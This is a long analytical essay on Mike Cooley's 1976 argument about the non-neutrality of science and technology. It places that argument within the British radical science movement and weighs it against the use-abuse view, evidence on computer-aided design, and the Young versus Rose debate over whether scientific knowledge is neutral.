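# Mike Cooley on the non-neutrality of science and technology

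## The 1976 essay and the movement it came from

The non-neutrality of science and technology is the claim that social interests shape science or technology itself, not only its uses. Mike Cooley (1976) defended it in *Contradictions of Science and Technology in the Productive Process*, using evidence from the drawing office and the machine shop, where computers and costly machinery were changing the work of draughtsmen, designers and manual workers. The sociologist Hilary Rose and the neurobiologist Steven Rose included the essay in their edited collection *The Political Economy of Science*. Cooley was arguing against the use-abuse view, which holds that science and technology are neutral and only their uses are good or bad. Many liberals and many Marxists in 1970s Britain held that view.

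Cooley (1934–2020) came from Tuam in the west of Ireland and worked as a welder and fitter at the town's sugar factory before studying mechanical engineering in Bremen. After a spell at the engineering firm Oerlikon in Zurich, he moved to London in 1957, worked for the aircraft maker de Havilland, and joined Lucas Aerospace as a design engineer in 1962. He specialised in computer-aided design (CAD), the use of computers to draw, calculate and modify engineering designs, and later took a doctorate in it. He was also a prominent trade unionist and was once the elected president of the draughtsmen's union DATA, as Parkin recalls in *Obituary*. DATA became TASS, the section of the Amalgamated Union of Engineering Workers (AUEW) for draughtsmen, designers and technical staff, and Cooley remained active there. He is best known for the Lucas Plan, a proposal by Lucas workers to make socially useful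 products instead of arms.

### A society against weapons research

The essay belongs to the radical science movement, the groups of scientists, engineers and students who from the late 1960s treated science as political. The movement's main British organisation was the British Society for Social Responsibility in Science (BSSRS), which, according to the BSSRS Archive (2009), grew out of a 1968 campaign against university research on chemical and biological weapons. One trigger came that year, when the Chemistry Society at Essex University invited a speaker from Porton Down, the government's chemical warfare establishment. Students occupying the university responded with a teach-in and asked Steven Rose and Jonathan Rosenhead to address it. ZNetwork's *Scientists Against the Machine* traces the group of scientists that became BSSRS partly to that meeting. The London organisers, who had young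 children, met in one another's kitchens, then pubs, then lecture rooms at Birkbeck College, as former members recall in The Seattle Star's *Science for the People* (2015).

BSSRS held its inaugural meeting on 19 April 1969 at the Royal Society, before more than 300 people. Maurice Wilkins, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of DNA, opened it by declaring a crisis in science and became the society's first president. Eighty-three eminent people backed the launch, including Francis Crick, Julian Huxley, Bertrand Russell, the philosopher A. J. Ayer and the Marxist crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Forty-four of the 83 were Fellows of the Royal Society. In *Beneath the White Coat*, Alice Bell describes a young woman who objected at the meeting that ordinary people never came into the Royal Society, and was told that ordinary scientists rarely did either. Two hundred people joined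 that day, and within a year the society had more than a thousand members.

The Bodleian Libraries' *British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, 1968-1973* records that the society's founders believed the development of science should depend on "the social choices of the community and the personal choices of the scientist". People could agree with this without having a theory of capitalism. Former members write in the BSSRS Archive that the society changed from "responsible" to "radical" during the 1970s, and the change began early. A manifesto, probably from 1970, contained the sentence "Science and technology serve the interests of those who fund them." In 1970, members also asked political questions in sessions at the Durham meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. When the chairman ruled the questions irrelevant, they occupied a lecture theatre under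 the banner "Science is not Neutral" and held their own debate.

Looking back in *Radical Science and Its Enemies*, Rose and Rose (1979) granted that the early movement had "few clear theoretical formulations". Its slogan could be read in at least three ways: that money and power decide which problems scientists work on, that the purposes of owners and managers shape the design of machines, or that social interests shape the content of knowledge, including its concepts and findings. The manifesto's sentence about funders supports only the first reading, since a laboratory can work on problems set by the Ministry of Defence and still get correct results.

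Members disagreed about how far to go. Bell found that throughout the 1970s the letters pages carried a steady stream of resignations from people who thought the society too committed to socialism, alongside letters from others who wanted more agitation. The Roses left early. Ienna (2023) writes in *A Radical Trajectory in Science Studies* that they found BSSRS not socialist enough, though Gary Werskey, a historian and fellow activist whom Ienna interviewed, attributed their departure to personal and sectarian differences. The physicist John Ziman wrote in 1971 that it would be a relief to be rid of "inept stunts". Two years later, he and the biologist Michael Swann, who both thought the society's new direction too radical, broke away to create the Council for Science and Society.

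Those who stayed criticised science under "late capitalism" in terms of class, whereas the founders had spoken of morality. In autumn 1972 a magazine, *Science for People*, replaced the society's newssheet. In the editorial of issue 27, its editors wrote that BSSRS had until then mostly tried to radicalise academic scientists and would in future work with shop-floor workers in industry. According to the BSSRS Archive, the movement's causes came to include hazards at work and the critique of scientific management. By the later 1970s, a footnote in *Notes from England*, in the American magazine *Science for the People*, described BSSRS simply as a society of socialists.

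### The case for the use-abuse view

There are good arguments for the use-abuse view, although in its later writing the movement mostly treats it as an error.

Its liberal form starts from the observation that a finding holds for everyone. How a nerve agent blocks an enzyme is the same fact for the weapons chemist and for the doctor who treats the victim. On this view, the wrong lies in someone's decision to make and use the weapon, so a scientist's duty is to refuse harmful work and warn the public. In *Science Is a Labour Process*, Robert Young, a historian of science who started the *Radical Science Journal*, summarised the position as leaving the content of science untouched and concentrating on vigilant control of its uses. He opposed this view but gave fair examples of its appeal. What one thinks of a bow and arrow depends on who is wielding it and at whom, and what one thinks of a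 car depends on who is driving it, where and why.

The liberal form made BSSRS possible. Ayer, a promoter of logical positivism, and Bernal, a Marxist, could support the same society because neither had to change his opinion about the nature of knowledge. The liberal form also helped the society's campaigns. In 1974 the psychologist Tim Shallice co-wrote a BSSRS pamphlet on the technologies the British state was using in Northern Ireland, including "interrogation in depth". The Seattle Star reports that interrogators hooded prisoners, stood them against a wall for up to 16 hours at a stretch, filled the room with white noise at 85 to 87 decibels and kept them awake for two or three days. Shallice knew the scientific literature on sensory deprivation, in which volunteers under far milder conditions had reported hallucinations and paranoid delusions. The case against the government was strong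 because these findings did not depend on anyone's politics. A critic who dismissed psychology as the ideology of the ruling class would have had to give up that evidence.

Anyone who argued that class interests shape the content of science also had to explain why this view would not lead to another Lysenko affair. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko won state backing for a biology that rejected genetics and was presented as proletarian, and Soviet geneticists lost their posts and in some cases their lives. The editors of the 1976 volumes took the problem seriously enough to print a chapter on it by the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin.

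The orthodox Marxist form of the view rests on a distinction between the forces of production (tools, materials, skill and knowledge) and the relations of production (who owns these things and commands their use). On this reading, the forces grow through history until the existing relations hold them back and a new class overthrows those relations. Science is one of the forces. Capitalists misuse it by directing it to weapons and profit, and waste it by leaving useful research undone. A socialist society would inherit the laboratories and factories and run them for everybody.

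The orthodox Marxist form can explain, as the liberal form cannot, why abuse keeps happening when so many individual scientists are decent people. It also took account of the economics of science. In 1936, in a chapter of the anonymous collective book *Britain Without Capitalists*, Bernal described science as an unusual industry because it changed the state of production, while other industries maintained it. Rose and Rose judged that the radicals of the 1970s had only slowly recovered that level of analysis before they moved beyond it. Werskey told Ienna that Harold Wilson's Labour government had absorbed "Bernalism" as a world-view in the 1960s, so the orthodox Marxist form had some influence on official policy as well as on the left.

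Both forms had practical problems that were hard to ignore by the early 1970s. Personal refusal depends on a scientist being free to choose, and an employer can usually hire someone else. The Rothschild report of 1971 further reduced that freedom with its principle that state and industry were customers for applied research and scientists were contractors. The orthodox Marxist form left its adherents with little to say to people who objected to a technology as such. Rose and Rose write that the left, anxious to protect jobs, failed to deal with the ecological objections to the supersonic airliner Concorde, and that the French Communist Party slowly and with difficulty came to support the nuclear power programme. These problems do not refute the view that knowledge is neutral, but they show that it gave poor guidance on the movement's disputes at the time, most of which concerned technologies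 and who controlled them.

### From moral protest to political economy

The Roses published *The Political Economy of Science* and its companion volume, *The Radicalisation of Science*, with Macmillan in November 1976. In *Metaphor In Orbit (Science is Not All Social Relations)*, first printed in 1979, they wrote that they had aimed to define the theoretical issues for a Marxist understanding of science under capitalism, drawing on several years of practice in the movement (Rose and Rose, 2023). They called the result a decisive break with the old left, which had assumed that natural science was objective and inherently progressive.

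The editors reached this position gradually. In 1972 they had named three themes of the movement: the use and abuse of science, its neutrality, and its self-management by those who work in it. As the decade went on, they came to see the separate abuses as a result of how the capitalist state had absorbed science into its machinery. Understanding that absorption requires asking who pays for research, who owns the results, and on what terms scientists and technicians work. These are questions of political economy, which a moral appeal to individual researchers does not answer.

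Some of the chapters came out of campaigns. The one on IQ testing was first written to oppose revived claims that intelligence differs innately between races. The Campaign on Racism, IQ and the Class Society issued a version as a pamphlet, and the authors reworked it for a confrontation with the psychologist Arthur Jensen at the Institute of Biology. Other contributors to the two volumes were more theoretical, such as the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond, who wrote on ideology in contemporary physics. In 1977 a committee under the sociologist Julius Gould singled out both books, along with BSSRS, for criticism in a report on Marxist and radical "penetration" of higher education. The Roses replied in Science for the People that Gould could not accept the movement's attack on the neutrality, objectivity and reductionism of "bourgeois science".

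Cooley's opening paragraph closely fits the editors' programme. He wrote that anyone who seriously examines how people abuse science has to look into "the very nature of the scientific process" and ask what part science plays in a society's ideology. He had in mind scientists who pledge not to use their knowledge or status "to promote practices which I consider dangerous". He called the scientific community's soul-searching important but limited, and objected that even "progressive" scientists still saw themselves as interpreters of a mystical world for a largely ignorant mass. His objection concerned who gets to speak as much as what science is, and he had spent his career among technical workers whom such scientists did not consult.

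### Four lectures

Cooley built the essay from four lectures. He gave the first in July 1972 at a summer school of his own union, AUEW-TASS. In November of that year he spoke to the Social Responsibility Group of the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, and in March 1973 to the Oxford Society for Social Responsibility in Science. He gave the last in February 1975 at the BSSRS conference "Is There a Socialist Science?". Trade unionists had therefore heard the material more than two and a half years before he presented it to the radical scientists of BSSRS. Cooley belonged to AUEW-TASS and helped to lead it, but speaking at the 1975 conference does not establish that he was a member of BSSRS.

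The movement's theorists put their case most boldly at the 1975 conference. Young gave the talk there that became *Science Is Social Relations*, and other members of the *Radical Science Journal* collective also read papers. Four and a half years later Young listed the complaints against the collective's position, which were that it was too theoretical for ordinary scientists, was idealist, and had too little contact with working-class struggles and the trade unions. A reviewer for the radical technology magazine *Undercurrents* found the society's meeting that year esoteric and elitist and wrote, of socialist science, "if that was it, I want no part of it". The complaint about trade unions, at least, did not apply to Cooley. Most members of the movement came from universities, as Ienna notes, but Cooley worked in the kind of office he was describing.

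In the same year Cooley took the subject to an audience of computer scientists in Germany. Cooley (1975), in *Computer Aided Design*, began with the widespread belief that automation and computers will by themselves free people from dull and back-breaking tasks for more creative ones. He remarked that "the salesmen of high capital equipment" took care to cultivate this belief. It is similar to the use-abuse view but more optimistic, because it holds that the machine is good regardless of who buys it.

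The essay's vocabulary comes partly from Marx and partly from the engineering industry, and its notes cite *Capital* alongside a history of the engineers' union and Robert Boguslaw's study of system design, *The New Utopians*. Cooley took from Marx the term "labour process", which covers work as purposeful activity, the material worked on and the tools used. Fixed capital is the machinery, buildings and equipment that a firm pays for once and uses over years. Taylorism is the "scientific management" of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, which splits work into timed tasks and moves planning from workers to managers. Deskilling is a job's loss of skill and judgement when managers subdivide it or engineers build it into a machine. Proletarianisation happens when professional or scientific staff come to work under the same conditions as other wage workers. Numerical control means running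 a machine tool from coded instructions prepared away from the shop floor.

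## Cooley's argument from the workplace

Cooley began by arguing that the wider public, as well as scientists, had to help deal with the abuse of science. Once an analysis reaches the scientific process itself, he wrote, abuse ceases to be merely a "problem of science" and "takes on a political dimension". The personal pledges of "progressive" scientists govern only what each of them agrees to work on. They do not affect the terms under which a firm employs people to use the results, which is where Cooley looked for the politics of science.

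Cooley made this argument in the booklet *Computer Aided Design: Its Nature and Implications*, which his union published in 1972, and returned to it in a 1975 conference paper, the 1976 essay, the book *Architect or Bee?* (1980) and a 1987 journal article. His plainest statements about the design of machines, as distinct from employers' use of them, come from the 1980s.

### The architect and the bee

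The essay's first note refers to the page of *Capital* on which Marx compares an architect with a bee. The bee builds better cells than many architects could, but the architect has the building in mind before anyone puts it up. Marx meant that human work combines planning with execution. Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, quoted the same page to describe what happens to architects when a computer system restricts what they can plan. The comparison gave Cooley a measure of harm that does not depend on wages or hours, by which a well-paid job is bad if someone else, or a program, has already done the thinking.

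Cooley's notes cite four other writers, two of them at second hand. William Fairbairn, whom Cooley cites through J. B. Jefferys's history of the engineers' union, was a Victorian engineer known for his portrait of the old millwright, who could calculate and draw as well as turn, bore and forge. Georges Friedmann, whom Cooley cites through the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, was a French sociologist who studied how mechanised industry fragmented trades. Robert Boguslaw wrote, with some irony, about system designers who treat people as just another "operating unit", and an unreliable one. William H. Whyte's *The Organization Man* described American professionals, including salaried scientists, who had given up their independence for a place in a corporation.

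These writers fit an argument that runs from the craftsman who planned his own work to the scientist who works to a company's plan. But Fairbairn's millwright is a weak baseline, because millwrights were the elite of their trade and most workers of the period had never had such freedom.

### Why dearer machines mean longer hours

The economic step in Cooley's argument is that fixed capital, in this case production equipment, was becoming more expensive and going out of date faster. Marx had called the second process "moral depreciation", in which a machine that still runs perfectly loses value when a cheaper or better one comes on the market. The owner has to earn back the machine's price before that happens, and every idle hour leaves less time to do so. An employer therefore has a reason to run the machine through the evening and night, and to get more work out of its operator.

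To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose a machine costs £200,000 and one shift comes to 2,000 hours a year. The table gives the machine's cost per hour of use, excluding interest, power and repairs.

| Useful life of the machine | One shift | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | £10.00 | £3.33 |
| Four years | £25.00 | £8.33 |

When the machine's useful life falls from ten years to four, its hourly cost on a single shift rises from £10 to £25. Running three shifts reduces this to £8.33. With an operator paid £2 an hour, the total hourly cost is £27 on one shift and about £11.67 on three, even if the employer pays double for evenings and nights. With equipment this expensive, an employer also gains more from a faster pace than from lower pay, which explains the pressure to work faster. If the operator on the single shift does an hour's job in 54 minutes, the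 employer saves £2.70, which is more than the operator earns in the hour.

The mechanism works only when there are enough orders to fill the extra hours and the operator's pace determines the output. It also weakens as equipment gets cheaper. In 1975 Cooley wrote that large firms looked to high capital equipment as a way of "negating" the law of diminishing returns, by which each addition of labour or plant tends to yield less than the one before. He remarked that workers at Fiat, British Leyland and Ford would not agree that the equipment had led to the industrial paradise its salesmen had promised.

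### From the machine shop to the drawing office

Cooley wrote in that paper that until about 1970, firms had used such equipment mainly in manual work, some of it highly skilled. The designers and technologists, some of whom had created the machines, took a "neutral, disconnected view" of the consequences or assumed that the same could not happen to their own "intellectual activity". He disagreed because he saw no economic difference between a machine tool and a computer terminal. If the terminal is expensive and soon obsolete, the employer has the same reason to introduce shifts and to time the work.

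In his 1987 account, Cooley explained that designers had felt safe because Taylorism had for decades made their work more interesting by bringing planning into the office. They saw each job through from start to finish, and their interest in it was enough to keep them working. But once the office had its own costly equipment, employers had a motive to divide intellectual work into routine tasks with set times. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer, had foreseen this possibility when he wrote that the division of labour could be applied "with equal success to mental as well as mechanical operations".

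Cooley compared this to a Trojan horse. He traced the image to a paper he gave at a CAD conference in 1976, the year of the essay. *Computerization Taylor's Latest Disguise* (Cooley, 1980) extended it from design to all white-collar work, including routine clerical tasks. The reasoning also applies to programmers, because in the 1970s they depended on large shared computers that no employer could afford to leave idle.

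Advocates of CAD answered that the computer would do the calculations and free the designer for creative work. Cooley replied that design cannot be divided in this way. A designer gathers some figures, makes a judgement, sees that it requires different figures, and goes back. The order of the steps varies with the product, and no one can say beforehand when the judgement will be needed. He described the person as slow, inconsistent and highly creative, and the machine as fast, consistent and not creative at all. When a machine returns figures almost instantly, the designer has to make judgements at the machine's pace.

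As evidence of the strain, Cooley cited mechanical design work examined by the AUEW, in some of which the rate of decision-making had risen by about 1,900 per cent, or twentyfold. He also cited experiments presented at a 1973 conference, in which an engineer's efficiency at a display screen fell by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 per cent in the second. The union was a party to the dispute and its figure comes from selected cases, so the figure cannot be generalised to all design work. The fall in efficiency is also a problem for Cooley's mechanism. If a machine costs £25 an hour and a tired engineer works at a quarter of full efficiency, the employer pays £100 in machine time for the work a fresh engineer would do in an hour. An employer who measured output as well as hours of use would have a reason to give the engineer a break.

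Cooley's most specific example was HARNESS, a software package for architects that treated a building as a communication route. The architect arranged ready-made elements along that route on a screen and could not use any others. Cooley called the package a sophisticated Lego set. Architects working for a local authority told a British Computer Society meeting that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years then struggled to find ordinary design jobs, because employers thought they had lost their skills. This is hearsay, but it describes a lasting loss, which a tiring shift pattern would not produce.

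### A test in two Scottish practices

In *The Effects of Computer Aided Draughting on Architectural Practice*, the quantity surveyor Trushell (1988) compared Cooley's predictions with what had happened at two practices, one in Edinburgh and one in Glasgow. He took from Cooley fourteen indicators of what follows when a firm installs computer draughting. He confirmed half of them and found the rest false or ambiguous.

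The confirmed half includes much of what the fixed-capital argument predicts. The working day and shift patterns changed, and far fewer people were needed. Prompts from the machine paced the architects' work, and intermediate deadlines, noise and isolation added to the stress. The effect on creativity was ambiguous and depended on what the system could do, so the evidence supported Cooley's claims about hours and pace better than his claims about the loss of imagination.

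Trushell also collected figures from writers who recommended CAD. Hamilton and Winterkorn advised in 1985 that a system had to run for 12 to 18 hours a day to repay its cost, which meant more than one shift. Reynolds had calculated in 1980 that a good graphics terminal cost as much as two draughtsmen. Since it also needed an operator, it had to do the work of at least three people to be worth buying. Cooley said employers would make calculations like these.

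The study's weaknesses could have hidden harm as well as exaggerated it. It covers only two firms, and neither kept records of individual performance from before the change. Trushell showed drafts to the people he had interviewed and softened his language at their request, changing "crisis" to "demands" and "awkward" to "complex". He concluded that CAD could benefit everyone in the construction process, though with some personal disadvantage to a few.

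### The employer's exposure

Cooley was most interested in the contradiction that the same investment makes the employer more vulnerable to the people who run the equipment. In the illustration, the owner has 200 working weeks to recover £200,000, or £1,000 a week. If the operators stop work for a week, the owner loses that £1,000. On three shifts the firm also loses 120 hours of production, compared with 40 on one shift. If ten such machines feed one another, none can run for long after one stops. The three operators of a single machine can then idle equipment that costs the firm £10,000 a week, while giving up about £400 in wages between them.

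Integration extends this power to designers. When the design computer supplies the instructions for numerically controlled machine tools, a stoppage by designers can quickly affect the shop floor, which in a traditional works might have had weeks of drawings in hand. Technical staff who had thought of themselves as professionals were losing their privileges, but they were gaining a bargaining position that Cooley's union could use.

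Deskilling, however, makes employers less vulnerable to strikes. Strikers have most power when nobody else can do their jobs, and Cooley's complaint was that employers were making jobs easy to fill. In 1987 he cited a 1979 report from the trade journal *American Machinist* that people with intellectual disabilities, with a mental age of 12, made the ideal operators of numerically controlled machines. If employers could staff their machines so easily, they could replace strikers within days. Employers are therefore most vulnerable where equipment is expensive and interlocked and the work still takes long training, as it did for many designers in the 1970s. They can also reduce the risk by holding stocks, sending work to subcontractors or buying a second machine, although each of these costs money that the new equipment was meant to save.

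### Gorz on whose side technicians are on

Cooley treats technical workers as joining the working class. The French social theorist André Gorz, who wrote a chapter for the same volume on the class position of scientists, was less sure. He had set out his reasons in *Technical Intelligence and the Capitalist Division of Labor* (1972), in the journal *Telos*. The next year the text became the centre of a debate in the American magazine *Science for the People*. Schevitz, Hales and colleagues (1973) explained in *Which Side Are We On* that a study group of technical workers in the Boston area had been arguing about whether a socialist society could use their skills. Some members thought their training had made them "a cancerous product of capitalism".

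Gorz distinguished between two kinds of workplace. In some plants, most of the staff are technicians who do routine work and have no authority over anyone. In others, technicians supervise and time production workers whom the firm treats as less competent. He thought the second kind was still much more common in Europe. In his view, technicians in those plants had to maintain both technical standards and the hierarchy, so they could not simply be counted as workers. The editors of the debate made a similar point about the police, who own no factories and live on wages but whose job is to enforce the existing order.

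This is a gap in Cooley's case. The draughtsman on a night shift and the engineer who sets the draughtsman's times may both be wage earners in the same union, but proletarianisation does not give them the same interests. Cooley's evidence describes people moving from Gorz's second kind of workplace to the first. Gorz agreed that this was happening, but he and Cooley differed over how far it had gone.

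Gorz was also more explicit about machines. In the text that Schevitz and colleagues reprinted, he wrote that capitalist relations had marked the productive forces so deeply that a revolution would fail unless it changed "the very nature of the productive forces", not only their use. He cited American experiments in which teams that organised their own work outproduced an assembly line, and concluded that employers must have been choosing control over efficiency. He also relied on reports from China during the Cultural Revolution, which seem less credible now.

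### Design or use

Much of Cooley's evidence is compatible with the use-abuse view. A defender of that view can accept all his figures about shift work and still blame the employer's scheduling rather than the computer. One way to test this reply is to change the employer's policy but not the machine, and see which harms remain.

Shift work and most of the speed-up would end the day the employer stopped requiring them. The employer is responding to the price of the machine, but a high price is not a social purpose built into a design. In the 1970s the price mostly reflected the cost of electronics, and it fell. A workers' co-operative that bought the same £200,000 machine would face the same £25 an hour and would have to decide who worked nights. It might share the burden more fairly, as one would expect on the use-abuse view.

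In HARNESS, by contrast, the restriction is in the software, not in the choice of problem or the hours of work. An architect who uses it can only arrange the elements in its library, however kind the employer is. But a client who wanted many similar buildings could have imposed a standard set of parts without computers. The example therefore shows that a design can embody a social decision, but not that computers caused that decision.

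Other cases fall in between. Trushell described a CAD system in which a project manager assigned each designer an area of the building. Designers could view one another's areas but alter only their own. The software made this division of labour possible, and the manager decided how finely to divide the work. The two practices he described also organised computer draughting differently, as one set up a separate computing partnership and the other kept its existing structure. Trushell adopted the view of the management researchers Buchanan and Boddy that managers' choices matter more than the technology does, and the difference between the two practices is some evidence for it.

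Cooley's best reply is that changing the owner would not be enough. In *Architect or Bee?* he recalled that Lenin had urged Soviet Russia in 1918 to study and teach the Taylor system. Cooley objected that people who spend their days under Taylorism will not develop the confidence to help run a society. Hill pointed out in a review of the 2015 edition that Cooley's own colleagues at Lucas are a counter-example, since they had that confidence after years in capitalist industry. The reply also concerns a method of organising work, which managers can apply with a stopwatch and no new machinery.

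The workplace argument therefore establishes less than the essay claims at the start. It shows that an employer's need to recover the cost of equipment shapes how people, including professional staff, work with it. It offers a few good examples concerning the design of machines, but does not address the content of scientific knowledge.

The common summary of Cooley's position, that technology embodies social choices, is closer to his later wording than to the opening of the 1976 essay. In *Political Implications*, a chapter of the American edition of *Architect or Bee?*, Cooley (1982) passed on the suggestion that "control" had stimulated technological change as much as "productivity" had. By 1987 he was writing that science and technology "embody assumptions of the society which has given rise to them". Yet in the same article he called for research into whether the problems of CAD were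 inherent in the way firms introduced it, or whether a "use/abuse model" could explain them.

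## Whether scientific knowledge itself is neutral

Cooley's workplace evidence concerns machines and the people who operate them. In the same years, part of the radical science movement made a bolder claim, that social interests influence the content of scientific knowledge itself. The movement split over this claim, partly because its slogan combined three claims that need different evidence.

### Problems, machines and content

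The easiest claim to support is that interests decide which problems scientists study. Young's examples in *Is Nature a Labour Process?* were oceanography, whose funding he thought made sense only because navies needed places to hide submarines, and seismology, which grew because governments wanted to monitor nuclear test bans. Someone who believes that knowledge is neutral can accept both examples, because the shape of the sea floor doesn't depend on who pays for the survey.

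A different claim is that interests shape the design of machines. Young pointed out that the Model T Ford had gears suited to mud and hills because American roads were poor. As roads and incomes improved, Henry Ford concentrated on cutting the price, and later manufacturers concentrated on speed, size and luxury. The car's design changed while the laws of mechanics stayed the same. A critic who claims that a particular design reflects someone's interests has to show that another workable design was available and that something other than physics ruled it out.

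The disputed claim is that interests affect the content of scientific knowledge. This can mean that they shape how scientists frame nature, including the concepts they use and what they accept as an explanation, or that they decide which statements are true. The two sides in the movement often argued past each other because one defended the claim about framing while the other attacked the claim about truth.

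Young's example of the Flixborough disaster shows how easily the claims are confused. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Lincolnshire killed 28 people, and the official inquiry blamed a temporary bypass pipe. In *Science Is Social Relations* Young objected that the company had chosen a highly explosive process to get round a rival's patent, and concluded that capitalist ideology had shaped the whole plant. If he was right about the patent, this is good evidence that commercial interests shaped the plant's design, but not that they shaped the chemistry, since his criticism depends on the process being as explosive as chemists said.

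### Young's case

Werskey, who helped found Young's *Radical Science Journal*, told Ienna that its first issue appeared in January 1974 and sold all 2,200 copies. The collective that ran the journal consisted mostly of historians, philosophers and sociologists of science, with some working scientists.

In the essay developed from his talk at the 1975 conference, Young reasoned that if science is not neutral, it must express some set of values, and that for a Marxist the ruling ideas of any period are those of its ruling class. He concluded that science under capitalism is capitalist science, without exception. He argued that anyone who exempts physics can expect science under socialism but not a socialist science. He used "ideology" to mean a world-view, which may be largely accurate, rather than a set of falsehoods.

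He based the argument on Marx's account of commodity fetishism. A price looks like a property of the thing for sale, although it depends on relations between the people who make and exchange such things. Young copied out Marx's passage with "scientific fact" in place of "commodity". The substitution is a good reminder that people produce facts by working, often in laboratories with strict hierarchies. But it does not show that a fact depends on those people's relations in the way a price does, since reorganising an industry can change a price but not the boiling point of a liquid.

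Young partly accepted this. In the same essay, he assured readers that "Newton's laws and the internal combustion engine 'work'". At a BSSRS conference in 1979, he said that ideology does not change the speed of light, the freezing point of water or the number of planets, but does affect how people conceive of planetary systems and classify states of matter. The number of planets has since turned out to depend on classification too. In 2006 astronomers adopted a new definition of "planet" that reduced the number from nine to eight, although nothing in the solar system had changed.

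Cooley's best evidence came from sciences that study people or compare them with animals. He listed terms from the biologist E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology*, such as "caste", "slave", "harem" and "division of labour", and argued that they could only have come from a competitive, hierarchical and sexist society. He cited Engels's complaint that writers read society's ideas into nature and then apply them back to society as eternal laws. Some members of the BSSRS group on sociobiology replied that a biologist can define "dominance" by observable behaviour and test claims about it, wherever the word came from. This is a good defence of a prediction about which animal gives way at a feeding place, but it does not justify applying the conclusion to company directors.

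Young had much less to offer on physics and chemistry. He asked what economic conditions lay behind the periodic table, and admitted that such questions were easier to answer in brain research. The political writer Peter Sedgwick had already criticised the philosopher Herbert Marcuse for claiming that a free society would establish different facts while taking all his examples from applied sociology. Young called the demand for examples from harder sciences fair and said it "still stands". He proposed historical research to meet it, for instance on whether seventeenth-century atomism had the same structure as the period's political theories of the self-owning individual. Such a similarity might explain why people found atomism attractive, but it would not settle whether atoms exist.

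### The Roses' objections

Rose and Rose took Young's essay as the journal's main theoretical statement. They agreed that science has social origins, but accused Young of treating this connection as an identity. A factory is both part of a system of social relations and a physical object. Their example was the asbestos factory at Hebden Bridge in Yorkshire. Social relations explain why the workers were exposed, but the workers inhaled physical asbestos fibres. Rose and Rose added that a theory that reduces things to their social causes cannot explain why one brick wall or one experiment is better than another.

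The Roses' other objection came from the campaign against Jensen's claims about race and IQ, which the psychologist Hans Eysenck had taken up in Britain. In 1977 the National Front, a British fascist party, gave schoolchildren a leaflet saying that Jensen and Eysenck had "proved" these claims. The Roses asked what a relativist could say in reply. They argued that if there is no standard for telling a true theory from a false one, Jensen has simply produced another body of knowledge, and an opponent can only express moral disapproval. They noted that the sociologist Barry Barnes, a consistent relativist, had called such researchers "new Galileos".

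They had some evidence that the journal was open to this danger, since one contributor, the mathematician Luke Hodgkin, had written in it that astrology "done seriously" was a science. Jensen was serious too, so seriousness is a poor test of whether work is scientific. By contrast, critics had discredited the psychologist Cyril Burt by showing that his claims were fraudulent. His studies had been a main support for the view that intelligence is inherited. The charge of fraud makes sense only if there is a fact about what Burt did and did not measure.

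### The collective's answer

The Radical Science Journal Collective replied in the early 1980s in *Science, Technology, Medicine and the Socialist Movement*. It wrote that "the enduring findings and theories of science are true" and that it had never called science "merely" social relations. It also denied the Roses' statement that Young had drawn heavily on Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher known for relativism, and said that Young had never cited Feyerabend or studied his work.

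The collective now preferred to analyse science as a labour process, and applied Marx's three elements to research. In one example, the raw material is a chemical, the tool is an ultracentrifuge, the purposeful activity is working out a sequence of amino acids, and the product is the structure of insulin. Someone has decided that this product is worth having, and the collective wanted scientists to contest such decisions when projects begin, not when the results reach a factory or office. This analysis made the collective's position easier to use in a workplace and moved the emphasis from the content of knowledge to the choice of problems and the design of machines, where the evidence was better.

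In its account of asbestos, the collective considered both the fibres and the social relations. It asked who had picked asbestos for insulation and brake linings, who had set the "safe level" of exposure, and why compensation law treated a slow disease as a kind of accident. Research can establish how the risk of disease rises with exposure. But if no level of exposure is free of risk, a regulator who sets a limit is also deciding how many deaths are acceptable, and an official figure can hide that decision. Criticising the figure still requires knowing what the fibres do, and the collective conceded that its approach "cannot cure the exposed worker".

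Its answer on race and IQ was weaker. The collective accepted that Jensen's work might well be bad science, but warned that refuting it on purely scientific grounds means accepting the idea of ranking people by a single quantity. It added that critics who do this have nothing left to say when a racist scientist has not "cooked the books". The warning about ranking is reasonable, because even an accurate test score does not settle how a school should treat a child. The other point is wrong, because critics can still show that honest data do not support a conclusion. Against Jensen, they can argue, without alleging fraud or adopting a rival world-view, that a trait can be strongly inherited within each of two groups while the difference between the groups comes entirely from their environments.

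The Roses therefore described Young's position unfairly in important respects. They wrote that the new idealists pretend "that objects do not exist at all", whereas Young had asked readers to stop treating things only as things and to "see them as social relations as well". Werskey told Ienna that the essay was "perfectly compatible" with the realist view that the findings of science are true. But Young gave the Roses reason to misread him by also writing that science "ultimately is" social relations, and that a socialist society would have "different facts, a different nature". When he raised relativism, he answered that the critic of one world-view should commit to another, which does not explain how to tell whether either is right.

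That question remained open. The Radical Science Journal Collective said it was trying to "demote" questions about the validity of knowledge "rather than answer them". Young later granted that nature exists independently of humanity but added that "we can build no socialist struggle on that". Campaigns against asbestos suggest otherwise, since they relied on the fact that the fibres damage lungs whether or not anyone knows it. The Roses were right that a political movement needs a way to tell good evidence from bad, although the opponent they chose mostly agreed that good evidence exists.

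The two sides were also closer on content than their language suggests. The Roses argued that sociobiologists had modelled animals on "economic man", who calculates the return on each investment. Like Young, they thought that capitalist society had supplied these concepts. The Roses and Young disagreed over whether science had the means to correct them.

### What Cooley's argument needs

The opening of Cooley's essay sounds like Young, but the argument that follows does not depend on Young's conclusion or on any law of physics being capitalist. The point about shift work and pace depends on the price of equipment, and the point about restrictive software depends only on the claim that interests shape design.

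An aircraft designer's calculation shows the difference. In a simplified version, the designer chooses the dimensions of a part, *x*, to minimise its cost, *C(x)*, while keeping the stress, *S(x)*, below the strength of the metal divided by a safety factor, *k*. The company chooses to minimise cost, though it could instead minimise repair time or favour a part that skilled fitters can make. Choosing *k* involves a judgement about acceptable risk. But the formula for *S(x)* comes from mechanics, and a designer who altered it for political reasons would produce parts that broke.

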